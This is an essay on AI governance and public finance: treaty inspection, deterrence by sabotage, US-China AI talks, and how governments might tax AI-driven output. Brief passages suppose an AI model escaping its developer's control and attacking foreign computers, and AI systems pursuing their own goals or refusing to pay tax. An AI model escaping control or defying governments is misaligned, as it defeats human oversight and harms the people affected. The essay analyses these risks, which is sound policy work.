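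Research is harder to inspect than chips because it can happen on a whiteboard. The draft relies on whistleblowers, interviews and monitoring of researchers' workplaces. According to the draft, the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number, but tens of millions of people may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

The draft's focus on training also rests on an outdated premise. In August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem able to do much towards creating superintelligence, but Claude has since led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. If models already in use can speed up that work, inspectors would have to monitor inference too, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more invasive and perhaps impossible.

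Nuclear treaties show that rivals can accept inspectors, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so by their own standard an AI treaty that failed four times in half a century would not be good enough. It could still delay superintelligence, which is valuable if researchers use the time to make AI safer. The draft concedes that neither government has the political will to sign.

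### Deterrence by sabotage

Without a treaty, states might still deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, makes this case. A state that races might lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. Because the rivals lose either way, they have reason to sabotage the project first, with anything from a cyberattack to a missile strike on a data centre. Each state expects this and so doesn't race. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the AI powers.

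The threat deters only if it is likely enough to work. Suppose a state would gain 100 from getting superintelligence first and lose 50 if rivals wrecked its project. If *q* is the probability that they stop it in time, racing pays when

100 × (1 − *q*) > 50 × *q*,

which is true whenever *q* is below two-thirds. If rivals have an 80% chance of noticing the project in time and a 70% chance of stopping it once they notice, *q* is only 56%, and the state races.

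The hardest part of sabotage may be noticing a rival's progress in time. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and the victim can retaliate afterwards, but a saboteur has to act before superintelligence exists, on evidence about a rival's software. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in early 2026, but outsiders didn't see the figures until November. Rivals with good spies might have known sooner, though they would still have had to decide whether the change justified a confrontation.

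Hendrycks and colleagues also assume that sabotage is relatively easy. A cyberattack might spoil one training run, but a developer with saved copies of the model and several data centres could start again. Bombing the data centres would cause a longer delay but could start a war between nuclear powers. A government would take that risk only if it believed that superintelligence was close and that its own survival was at stake. Forecasters disagree by decades about when superintelligence will arrive.

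It is also unclear what would provoke an attack. Several companies openly aim to build superintelligence, so a rival could call almost any large data centre a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the danger of miscalculation and recommend clear warnings about how a conflict would escalate, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities.

The claim that deterrence already works is hard to reconcile with the nearly $700 billion that five American companies planned to invest in 2026, mostly in AI. The companies may be leaving the risk of an attack to the government, or they may doubt that anyone would attack. The threat may still make leaders more cautious as AGI gets closer, but it is a poor substitute for inspection and requires much of the same information. The draft treaty proposal lists as an advantage that chips gathered in declared facilities are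 easier to disable.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have announced no limits on it that inspectors could check. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

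US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement after the talks contained that commitment.

The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. If an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese computers, American officials could explain what had happened before Beijing mistook the attack for a deliberate one. But the channel depends on both sides telling the truth, and neither has agreed to let the other check its claims.

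### Signs that enforcement is failing

Even when officials can't find a hidden site, they should watch for signs that one may exist, such as gaps in the chip and power records or well-known researchers disappearing from public work without a new employer. Each sign has innocent explanations, so the case for a surprise inspection is much stronger when several appear together.

False alarms are likely to be common, because most data centres will obey the rules. If 5 out of 1,000 break them, and a monitoring system flags 90% of violators and 2% of everyone else, it will flag about 24 sites, of which only four or five are violators. Shutting down all 24 would mostly punish sites that had obeyed the rules, so an alarm should normally lead to an inspection. The regulator should publish how many alarms the inspections confirm. If very few are confirmed, or nobody outside the regulator can repeat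 the test, the system needs fixing.

Inspectors may also come to depend on the companies they inspect. The natural agency to test American models is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the Atlantic Council says it is underfunded and has no confirmed director. Anthropic has promised staff and a "significant compute allocation" to help the government with testing. This is probably useful, but a regulator that needs a company's chips to test its models will find it harder to offend that company. Other warning signs of dependence are auditors whom the developer chooses and pays, inspectors who leave for jobs at the laboratories, and years of reports without a serious finding. A fee on all large developers could pay for the government's own chips and staff.

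A government could also use its powers against opponents. Months before the June order, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of Claude. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new controls, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. This doesn't prove retaliation, because the Amazon report gave officials a real reason to act. But Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, suspected that the main purpose was to hurt a disliked company, and the secrecy made that suspicion hard to rebut. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could give its own party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other party.

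The signs to look for are different treatment of similar models, conditions unrelated to safety, and orders without published reasons or an end date. The Atlantic Council article proposes that the government write down its evidence of broad, continuing harm before it suspends a public model, and send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, so the time limit would not have shortened them, but Congress would have seen from the written finding whether the government had good evidence.

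## Estimating how much tax revenue AI labour would remove

Before changing its taxes, a government needs to know how much revenue it could lose to AI labour. The average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, raises about half its tax from labour and 30% from consumption, according to Mint's *How to share the AI windfall*. The US federal government gets about two-thirds of its revenue from labour and has no national consumption tax to make up for lost revenue.

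Federal revenue also relies heavily on the best-paid workers. The top 10% of American earners pay 76% of federal individual income tax, or roughly a third of all federal revenue. Many of them are lawyers, analysts and software developers, whose jobs AI is likely to affect early. These figures come from *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a November 2026 brief from RAND, an American research institute. The brief estimates that AI could displace 10–15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years.

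### Four scenarios for federal revenue

The RAND researchers simulated a 10% shock to employment, varying whether displaced workers find new jobs and how much AI costs. A few dominant companies might charge monopoly prices and earn large profits, which the state can tax. Or competition, including from open-weight models, might push the price down to the cost of running the models. The companies that buy AI compete with one another in every scenario, so when AI is cheap they cut their own prices, which causes deflation.

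Under existing law, the brief's "labour taxes" raise 14.0% of GDP and business taxes 2.8%. The 14.0% seems to include all individual income tax, even on dividends and capital gains, because taxes on labour alone raise only about two-thirds of federal revenue, or 11% of GDP. Freedom Bunker's *Robo-cession* (2026), a sceptical commentary on the brief, lists the change in total revenue for all four scenarios. In the table, changes are in percentage points of GDP, and "labour taxes" has the same broad meaning. For the first, third and fourth scenarios, the change in labour taxes is the change in total revenue minus the change in business taxes.

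| Scenario | Price of AI | New jobs? | Labour taxes | Business taxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Monopoly | Yes | +0.2 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Hyperconcentration | Monopoly | No | −1.5 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| Price shocks | At cost | Yes | +1.6 | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| System breaks | At cost | No | +0.5 | −2.1 | −1.6 |

Tax revenue depends more on whether people find new jobs than on the price of AI. It rises in both scenarios where they find work and falls in both where they don't. In the worst case, federal revenue falls by nearly a tenth, or about $500 billion a year at today's level.

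Oddly, labour taxes rise in the last scenario, even though a tenth of workers lose their jobs for good. Freedom Bunker suggests that deflation is shrinking GDP, so the same tax is a larger share of it. If so, the table understates the lost revenue. Suppose GDP is $100 and falling prices cut it to $95. Revenue in "system breaks" would drop from $16.80 to $14.40, a loss of 14%. Even in "price shocks", revenue would fall slightly, to $16.60. Falling prices would also reduce the government's own costs, but not its debt.

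RAND describes the four scenarios as extreme end points, and the 10% shock is an assumption, not a forecast. The totals cover only revenue, but spending on unemployment benefits would rise at the same time. Finding new jobs also takes time, and in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, the longer report behind the brief, Price and Suresh (2026) warn that the shock would be equivalent to a recession even if displaced workers eventually found similar pay.

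### One worker on $100,000

A single employee shows where the money goes. Take an unmarried American who earns $100,000 in 2026, has no other income and claims the standard deduction of $16,100. At the rates published by the IRS (2025), income tax on the remaining $83,900 is $13,170. The worker and the employer each pay payroll tax of 7.65%, which adds $15,300. The federal government therefore collects $28,470. (The 2027 brackets in NerdWallet's *IRS Announces 2027 Income Tax Brackets, Updated Standard Deduction* would lower this by about $280.)

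The employer spends $107,650 on this worker, including its half of the payroll tax. If it buys a $20,000 AI service instead, it saves $87,650. This example assumes that the worker finds no other job and that the AI company makes $4,000 in profit, a 20% margin.

If the employer keeps the saving as profit, corporate tax at 21% brings in $18,407, and the AI company pays another $840. The government recovers about $19,200 and loses a third of the original revenue. If competition forces the employer to pass the whole saving on to customers, only the AI company's $840 remains, a loss of 97%. The AI company's profit margin hardly matters, because the tax would be just $4,200 even if the entire $20,000 were profit.

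The next table adds a case in which the worker finds a new job at $70,000, which brings in $17,280 in tax, counting both halves of the payroll tax.

| | Employer keeps the saving | Customers get the saving |
|---|---|---|
| No new job | $19,200 | $840 |
| New job at $70,000 | $36,500 | $18,100 |

As in the RAND scenarios, the government collects the most tax when profits are high and people find work. Revenue is the same whether the employer or a monopolist AI company earns the profit, as long as both pay American corporate tax in full.

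The example leaves out two large offsets. The first is tax on shareholders. Profits paid out as dividends can be taxed again, at up to 23.8%. If the two companies paid out all their after-tax profit to people taxed at that rate, the government would collect about $36,500 even if the worker found no new job, which is more than the worker had paid. It would break even if slightly over half the profit went to such shareholders. But investors hold much of their capital in tax-protected accounts (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026), and companies can postpone the tax by retaining their profits. Without any tax on shareholders, the corporate rate would have to rise to 31% to make up the loss in this example. For the economy as a whole, Price and Suresh think the corporate rate would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour.

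The other offset depends on how customers spend the $87,650. If they spend it on restaurants and home repairs, it becomes someone else's wages, and the government taxes it again. This offset lasts only as long as there are jobs AI can't do more cheaply than people. The $840 is therefore a lower limit that applies when displaced workers can't find other work.

### A ceiling on revenue from labour

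A government could respond by taxing the remaining workers more, but there is a limit to how much revenue that can raise. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) derives this limit from a standard model of the economy. Let *a* be the capital share of income, so workers get 1 − *a*. Let *e* measure how strongly work responds to tax. If *e* is 0.25, a 1% cut in the part of each wage that workers keep makes them work about 0.25% less.

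Revenue from a labour tax at rate *t* is *t* × (1 − *a*) × output. A higher rate takes more of each wage but also reduces work, and with it output. Output shrinks in proportion to (1 − *t*) raised to the power *e*(1 − *a*), so the government collects the most at

*t* = 1 / (1 + *e*(1 − *a*)).

The largest possible revenue, as a share of output at that rate, is then

(1 − *a*) / (1 + *e*(1 − *a*)).

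With *a* = 0.4 and *e* = 0.25, this is 0.6 / 1.15, or 52%. The last column below shows what the US government would collect at today's average tax rate on labour. Federal taxes on labour alone are about 11% of GDP, so that rate is about 18% if labour gets 60% of income.

| Capital share | Highest possible labour tax revenue (share of GDP) | Tax rate needed | Revenue at today's rate (share of GDP) |
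|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 52% | 87% | 11% |
| 0.55 | 40% | 90% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 19% | 95% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 99% | 1% |

The ceiling falls mainly because labour's share of income shrinks. It barely depends on how people respond to tax. With a capital share of 0.8, doubling *e* to 0.5 lowers the ceiling only from 19% to 18%.

No government would charge 95%, so the ceiling is more useful as a warning than as a target. At a capital share of 0.8, the United States could in theory still raise its present 11% of GDP from labour, but only by taking 55% of the average wage. The model holds the capital stock and any consumption tax constant. Korinek and Lockwood point out that AI powerful enough to shrink labour's share this much would probably increase output enormously, so total wages could rise or fall even as their share of GDP shrinks.

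### Whether the tax code favours machines

Tax can also affect how many workers companies replace. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxes labour at an effective rate of about 25%, and equipment and software at about 5%. RAND identifies several causes of this gap. Employers owe payroll tax on people but not on software, and they can write off equipment faster than it wears out. The top income tax rate is also 37% on wages but 20% on long-term investment gains (the 23.8% above includes a separate investment tax). Carter Price, who co-wrote the brief, calls early write-offs "a direct subsidy for displacing human workers" in RAND's *Preserving Jobs and Tax Revenue in the Age of AI* (2026).

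In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, a Cato Institute article, Michel (2026) disputes nearly all of this. A company deducts wages from its taxable profit in the year it pays them. Since 2025 it can do the same with equipment, so $100,000 of either saves it $21,000 in corporate tax that year. Michel calls this equal treatment and thinks the 5% estimate is largely the result of failing to account for when companies take deductions. Michel also thinks employers' payroll tax does little to discourage hiring, because in the long run companies offset it by paying lower wages.

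On this view, the overall tax burdens on labour and investment are similar. The Treasury puts the average federal tax rate on labour at 17%. The rate on corporate equity can be about 40%, including shareholders' tax, and average effective rates on investment are generally between the mid-20s and the mid-30s.

Michel's argument about write-offs is persuasive, at least for a company choosing between a wage bill and a machine of the same price. The payroll argument is weaker over the few years in which AI might spread, because employers rarely cut the pay of existing staff. But an employer comparing a $107,650 worker with a $20,000 service would switch under almost any tax code, so the tax bias probably affects only close decisions.

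A tax code that treats a company the same way whether it uses workers or AI could still lose a great deal of revenue when AI replaces workers. Employers deduct wages from their taxable profits and workers then pay income tax on them, but an AI system pays no income tax. Whether the state gets that money back depends on the profits of the companies involved and on who owns their shares.

### Why the labour share fell

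The American labour share of income has fallen by only about 0.1% a year over 73 years, according to *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy. That income went mostly to housing (rents and mortgage payments) and to the self-employed, while the share going to productive capital such as machinery and software did not rise. The paper therefore disputes the claim that machines have already been taking income from workers, which is often the starting point for worries about tax revenue.

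Michel goes further and denies any lasting fall in the labour share. After depreciation and taxes, it has returned to near its historical average of 69%. Depreciation explains much of the gap between this figure and the usual 57–60%. If a firm has $100 left after paying for materials, pays $60 in wages and spends $13 replacing worn-out equipment, labour gets 60% of the $100 but 69% of the remaining $87. The second measure is arguably better for tax purposes, because companies can deduct the $13.

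The sceptics seem to be right that automation hasn't eroded the tax base so far. The past record is weaker evidence about AGI, since earlier machines left many tasks that only people could do. Michel accepts that the future could be different.

ITIF also calculates that, because the economy keeps growing, tax revenue would not decline unless the labour share fell by five percentage points in a single year, from 57%. That threshold looks too high. If the economy grows by 4% in dollar terms, labour income falls once the share drops below 54.8%, a decline of just over two points. A five-point threshold requires either growth of nearly 10% or substantial tax on the income that moves to capital. Even a two-point fall in one year would be far outside historical experience, but a slower decline could still leave a government short of money if its costs grew with the economy.

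### Whether growth would make up the loss

Part of the sceptics' case finds support in the most extreme scenario of a September 2026 working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which is affiliated with the AI developer. In that scenario, the labour share falls from 60% to about 45% by 2030 and unemployment reaches 11.9%. But GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, so total labour income hardly changes, according to Qazinform's *AI could boost U.S. GDP by up to 32% by 2030*. At today's average tax rate, labour taxes would fall from 11% of GDP to about 8%, but they would raise about as much money as they would have without AI because the economy would be larger.

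The government would still need more revenue than before. Korinek and his coauthors calculate that keeping the incomes of office workers and professionals at their no-AI level would require transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare together. The extra output could pay for these transfers, but it would go mainly to the owners of capital, whose income would be 81% higher.

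Other American estimates also find that faster growth would help the federal budget, but that other effects of AI could offset part of the gain. The Yale Budget Lab projects up to $216 billion of extra federal revenue in 2030 if AI advances rapidly, a gain of 3.3%, but warns that a shift towards lower-taxed capital income could reduce it, as TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) reports. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) find that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the deficit by about five percentage points of GDP by 2036. Effects specific to AI, including the shift towards capital income and the cost of supporting displaced workers, could undo more than half of that improvement.

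*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates that if productivity grew half a percentage point faster each year and everyone shared the benefit, federal debt after 30 years would be lower by 39% of GDP. Three-quarters of the reduction comes from spending growing more slowly than the economy, for example because Social Security payments to people already retired rise only with prices. Higher revenue accounts for only two of the 39 percentage points. If Congress raised spending in line with national income, as it has usually done outside the largest programmes, most of the reduction would disappear.

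In Gordon and Patel's scenarios in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, debt falls most, by 49 points, when many people lose their jobs permanently and owners of capital get all the gains. This scenario also assumes that AI adds twice as much to productivity growth, so it doesn't show that job losses help the budget, even though it seems to contradict RAND's result. RAND starts from lost jobs while Gordon and Patel start from faster growth, and much of their disagreement is about how much extra output AI produces for each job it takes.

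Europe has a similar problem even if nobody becomes unemployed. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the 27 EU countries, where governments generally tax labour more than capital and pay for most health care and education. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12% and wages rise too, but the labour share falls. As incomes rise, people want 11.3% more public services, while existing tax rates can pay for only 7.3% more without a larger deficit. The deficit grows by nearly 1% of the economy if governments meet this demand, and shrinks by 1.5% if they freeze services at their present level.

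### Job losses so far

These losses are not yet visible in the totals. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, federal receipts from individual income tax rose by 7.1% and from payroll tax by 3.6%, according to Congressional Budget Office figures cited by Freedom Bunker. Corporate tax receipts fell by 15.6% during the AI investment boom, partly because a 2025 law let companies deduct more of their investment immediately. In the one-worker example, corporate tax recovered most of the lost revenue, so the government may have to wait for that money while companies are still building data centres.

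The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 121,401 announced American job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first ten months of 2026, more than twice the number for all of 2025. The monthly figure peaked at 38,579 in May and fell to 1,265 in October. The count relies on the reasons employers give, and some may blame AI because investors would rather hear about it than about weak sales. Even if every one of those workers had earned $100,000 and never worked again, and the only tax replacing theirs was the AI seller's $840 per worker, the government would lose about $3.4 billion a year, or 0.06% of its receipts.

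Studies that don't rely on employers' explanations have found little job loss from AI so far. The Yale Budget Lab's tracker shows no link between how exposed a job is to AI and changes in employment. Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Economic Policy Research see little sign of significant job losses from AI, apart from a difficult market for new graduates. That exception matters because layoff counts don't include people whom companies never hire. An accounting firm that stopped recruiting trainees would announce no cuts, but the lost tax revenue would grow slowly as its older staff retired.

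## Choosing what to tax when AI does the work

A government that loses revenue from taxing wages could instead tax company profits, automation, compute, tokens, consumption or rents. In economics, a rent is income beyond what an owner needs to keep supplying something. Land is the classic source, because the amount of land stays the same however much its owners earn.

| Tax on | Who ends up paying | What it discourages | If wages nearly vanish |
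|---|---|---|---|
| Company profits | Shareholders, and workers too if companies invest less | Investment, unless companies can deduct its full cost | Works if AI brings large profits; fails if competition or reinvestment keeps taxable profits low |
| Robots or automation | Companies that automate, then their customers | Replacing people with machines | Has few wages left to protect, but can still raise money as a tax on capital |
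| Compute | Owners of chips, then customers of businesses that use AI | Building data centres | Becomes more useful, especially if AI systems reinvest what they earn |
| Tokens | Users of AI, then customers of businesses that use it | Using AI, whether productively or wastefully | Works while people buy AI services for themselves |
| Consumption | Everyone who spends, including owners of capital | Paid work, but not saving | Works while people consume most of what the economy produces |
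| Rents from land and other scarce assets | Owners of the assets | Very little | Works, but may raise too little |

A narrow tax needs a very high rate. In the earlier example of a $20,000 AI service that replaces a worker on $100,000, the government ended up $27,630 short if customers got the whole saving. To make that up, it would need a 138% tax on the AI service. Even taking all the AI company's $4,000 profit would leave it far short. But customers still have the $107,650 they used to spend on the worker's output, so a tax that took 26% of their spending would be enough.

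Rents are attractive to tax because taxing them hardly changes anyone's behaviour. Korinek and Lockwood list several sources of rent that AI could make more valuable, including radio spectrum, satellite orbits, unique datasets and monopoly profits. But a rent is hard to distinguish from a reward for taking a risk. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 billion on a project with a one-in-five chance of earning $50 billion. If it succeeds, the extra $40 billion looks like a rent. But if the government took all of it, nobody would try the next such project, because it would offer only a one-in-five chance of getting the $10 billion back.

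### Why economists object to taxing machines

The standard objection to taxes on robots and compute comes from a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Under its assumptions, a government should tax what people earn and consume, but not what companies buy to use in production.

Suppose a bakery can make a batch of bread with $30 of labour or $25 of machine time. A $10 tax on the machine time makes labour cheaper, so the bakery stops using the machine. The batch then costs $5 more to produce, and the government collects nothing. A tax on bread would raise money and leave the bakery free to use the cheaper method.

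Compute is an input to drug research, weather forecasting, fraud detection and much else. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) compares a compute tax to a tax on steel during the industrial revolution. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) argues that the tax would be as hard to define as limits on AI chips, because companies could relabel their computing to escape it.

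Albrecht also considers whether governments should subsidise compute, since companies that make it cheaper also benefit people who don't pay them. He doubts anyone could set the subsidy correctly. A tax can be justified by the same logic if AI harms people other than its developers. Korinek and Lockwood leave such harms, including risks to human survival, out of their analysis. A government could therefore accept their argument about revenue and still want a compute tax for safety.

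### When a small robot tax makes sense

The theorem assumes that a government can tax different kinds of work at different rates. In practice, income taxes depend on how much people earn, so a full-time clerk and a part-time engineer with the same income pay the same tax. Two groups of economists have found that this limitation can justify a small tax on robots.

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) model an economy in which robots can replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government wants to help routine workers, such as clerks, but can see only people's incomes. If it gives generous help to everyone with a clerk's income, a non-routine worker such as an engineer can work a few hours a week, earn the same as a clerk and collect the same help. A robot tax narrows the gap between their hourly wages, which makes this less tempting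 and lets the government give clerks more help.

In the paper's 2020 revision, the best tax on robots is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after that, and zero from then on. In the model, people choose an occupation before they start work and can never change it. The tax helps older routine workers, who can't switch, and ends when they retire because the government wants young people to learn non-routine skills. Later governments would be tempted to extend it. By the paper's estimate, the existing American tax on robots is 1.8%, so the 2.2% rate for the decade from 2028 would hardly change it.

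*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) makes fewer assumptions about how robots and people work together. It starts from measurements of how robots change wages at each level of income, and assumes competitive companies whose output doubles when all their inputs double. The April 2022 draft arrives at a robot tax of 3.78% to 6.42%. Other versions give a lower range of 1% to 3.7%, according to MIT IDE's *When Robots Proliferate, Should Protectionism Prevail?* (2019) and *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an MIT news article about the published paper.

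A rate in this range would save few jobs from cheap AI, because a 6.42% tax would add only $1,284 to the cost of the $20,000 AI service. Costinot and Werning also find that the best rate may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then does less to widen inequality.

It isn't clear that either result carries over to AGI. Costinot and Werning use evidence on American industrial robots between 1990 and 2007, and both results depend on automation hurting lower-paid workers most. If AI mainly lowers the pay of lawyers and programmers, it narrows the wage gap, and the same reasoning could favour a subsidy. If AI pushes nearly all wages towards zero, a robot tax would have little wage gap left to narrow.

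### Taxing consumption while people are the main consumers

Korinek and Lockwood divide the future into two stages. In the first, AI does more and more of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. The main tax should then be on consumption.

Such a tax reaches every source of spending money. If a shop adds 25% to its prices, a fifth of what customers pay goes to the government, whether the money came from wages, dividends or an inheritance. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax at rate *t* is equivalent to a tax of

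*t* / (1 + *t*)

on wages, plus a one-off tax at the same rate on the wealth people already have. With *t* = 25%, both are 20%. As wages shrink, the part that discourages work shrinks with them.

A consumption tax also does not reduce the reward for saving. Suppose someone can spend $100 now or save it for a year at 5% interest. If the government takes 20% of all spending, the person can have $80 of goods now or $84 of goods next year, so waiting still brings 5% more. If it takes 20% of the interest instead, the person can have $100 of goods now or $104 next year, so waiting brings only 4% more.

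Replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would take a rate of about 37.5%, because federal, state and local governments collect about 25% of GDP in tax and consumption is about two-thirds of income. A rate that high would give people more reason to buy on the black market or do things for themselves, such as washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore set higher rates on digital services than on other things, because digital services are easy to monitor. The change would also be hard on pensioners, who paid income tax while they worked and would pay tax again when they spent their savings.

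Consumption taxes usually take a larger share of income from the poor, who save a smaller share of it. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing each person's income minus net savings, at rates that rise with that amount. Someone who earned $10 million and saved $9 million would pay a high rate on the remaining $1 million.

A token tax can fit this first stage if it covers only final use. Lockwood would tax someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter but not someone who uses it for an advertising campaign, according to extracts from an article by the journalist Peter Coy in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. Customers would pay tax on the advertised product instead. Albrecht points out that a token tax that exempts business use is just a sales tax on AI services. That seems right, and a country with a value-added tax (VAT), which refunds businesses the tax on their inputs, may not need a separate token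 tax.

### Harvesting from AI systems that keep what they earn

In the second stage, AI systems use a growing share of the economy's output. The systems might belong to a few people who already have everything they want to buy, or they might pursue goals of their own. In either case, the profits go into more chips, power plants and robots. A consumption tax would raise little, because people would buy only a small part of what the economy produced.

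The government would then have to tax the AI systems' capital. A higher tax would give people more this year, but the capital would grow more slowly. Suppose the capital is worth *K* and grows by a factor *g* each year, after subtracting what the AI systems choose to spend. If the government takes a share *t*, people receive *t* × *g* × *K* this year, and (1 − *t*) × *g* × *K* remains to grow.

In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, the best rate is

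*t* = 1 − *β*,

where *β* is the weight people give to next year's well-being compared with this year's. Economists often put *β* at about 0.96, which gives a rate of 4%. More patient societies would take less. The growth rate doesn't appear in the formula because faster growth has two effects that exactly cancel out. It makes leaving capital to grow more rewarding, but it also makes people richer in future, so they have less need to wait.

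In a variant, people care more about keeping their consumption steady over time. If capital grows by 20% a year, they want more of the money early, and the best tax rate rises to about 11%. The table starts with capital of 100 that grows by 20% a year before tax. It also shows a tax rate of 20%, which is too high for the capital stock to keep growing.

| Tax on the stock | Revenue in year 1 | Revenue in year 10 | Revenue in year 30 |
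|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.8 | 17 | 291 |
| 11% | 13.2 | 24 | 89 |
| 20% | 24.0 | 17 | 7 |

The 4% tax brings in the least at first, but overtakes the 11% tax in year 15. These rates apply to the whole stock of capital, so each tax takes a larger share of the year's growth than its rate. In the first year, capital grows by 20 and the 4% tax takes 4.8, or 24% of that growth.

Governments could build on corporate tax, which already applies to owners that aren't people. But it currently lets companies deduct depreciation and interest, which exempts much of the ordinary return on capital. An AI company that reinvested nearly all its surplus might report little taxable profit, so a harvesting tax would have to cover everything the company accumulated.

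Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, thinks the second stage is either less radical than it sounds or beyond the reach of taxation. If people still control the AI, taxing its owners would resemble the taxes on dividends, capital gains and corporate profits that most countries already have, partly because citizens would otherwise see the system as illegitimate. A very rich society could easily accept somewhat slower investment in exchange for that legitimacy. Weinzierl also asks why an AI that people don't control would let them tax its owners. This second objection is hard to answer because the model assumes that AI systems pay whatever the government charges. It can help governments set the rate, but it doesn't show how to collect the tax from an AI that refuses to pay.

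### Whether a tax on capital falls on workers

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. A worker can use only so many hammers, so as tools become plentiful, their owners earn less from each one and workers become more valuable. Once robots can use the hammers, owners can keep adding more of both, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners.

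The richest 1% of Americans already hold 54% of the shares that households own in public companies, and the poorer half hold 1%. Trammell therefore wants a worldwide capital tax with rates that rise with wealth. He accepts that it would slow growth more than such a tax would today, because saving would drive growth directly in an automated economy.

Capital could also leave countries that tax it. If an investor has equal amounts in two countries, earns 5% a year and reinvests everything in the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At a 100% annual return, this would take no more than a year. Automated factories could be built almost anywhere, including in international waters, because they would not need local workers.

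Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that workers would pay for such a tax even if every country adopted it. Savers want a certain return after tax, and if they can't get it, they consume more and invest less. Capital becomes scarcer until its return before tax rises enough to satisfy them. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall.

A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers get 60, and savers require a 4% return after tax. Machines also lose 6% of their value each year, so using capital costs companies 10% a year. A 20% tax on that return raises the pre-tax return savers need from 4% to 5%, which raises the cost of using capital to 11%. In a standard model where labour always gets 60% of output, companies then use about 15% less capital, and wages fall from 60 to 56.3. The government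 collects 3.4 and workers lose 3.7, so workers would be worse off even if they received all the revenue.

Trammell and Albrecht differ mainly in whether they assume wages are still an important source of income. Trammell considers an economy in which people earn almost nothing from work compared with what capital earns. Little of the tax can fall on wages in that economy because they are so small, and the tax's main drawback is slower growth. Albrecht considers the years before that, when capital might take 60% or 70% of income and workers would still need machines to be productive.

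Albrecht also doubts that the economy will reach Trammell's end point. Unless machines can replace people perfectly at everything, getting there requires capital to keep growing without limit, and so the return on it must stay high however much of it exists. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return, the next machine must always earn at least 33% a year. A shortage of land or energy could bring the return below that level and stop the growth.

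For a government choosing taxes today, Albrecht has the stronger case, because labour still gets more than half of American income. But Albrecht's argument applies only to the ordinary return on new investment. A tax on monopoly profits need not reduce investment, and owners can't escape a new tax on a data centre they have already built. They could soon shrink the value being taxed, though, by not replacing the hardware, which would lose about two-thirds of its value in three years at Albrecht's rate of depreciation.

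Even at the end point, governments could raise money without taxing capital. In a note added in January 2026, Trammell accepts that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving. Taxing natural resources would not either, but they account for only about 5% of world income. Trammell still objects to consumption taxes because of their effect on power. Everyone would have something to spend, but a few families would still come to own nearly all the machines. A government can therefore rely on consumption taxes if it mainly wants revenue, but concern about who controls the economy is a reason to tax large fortunes or inheritances as well.

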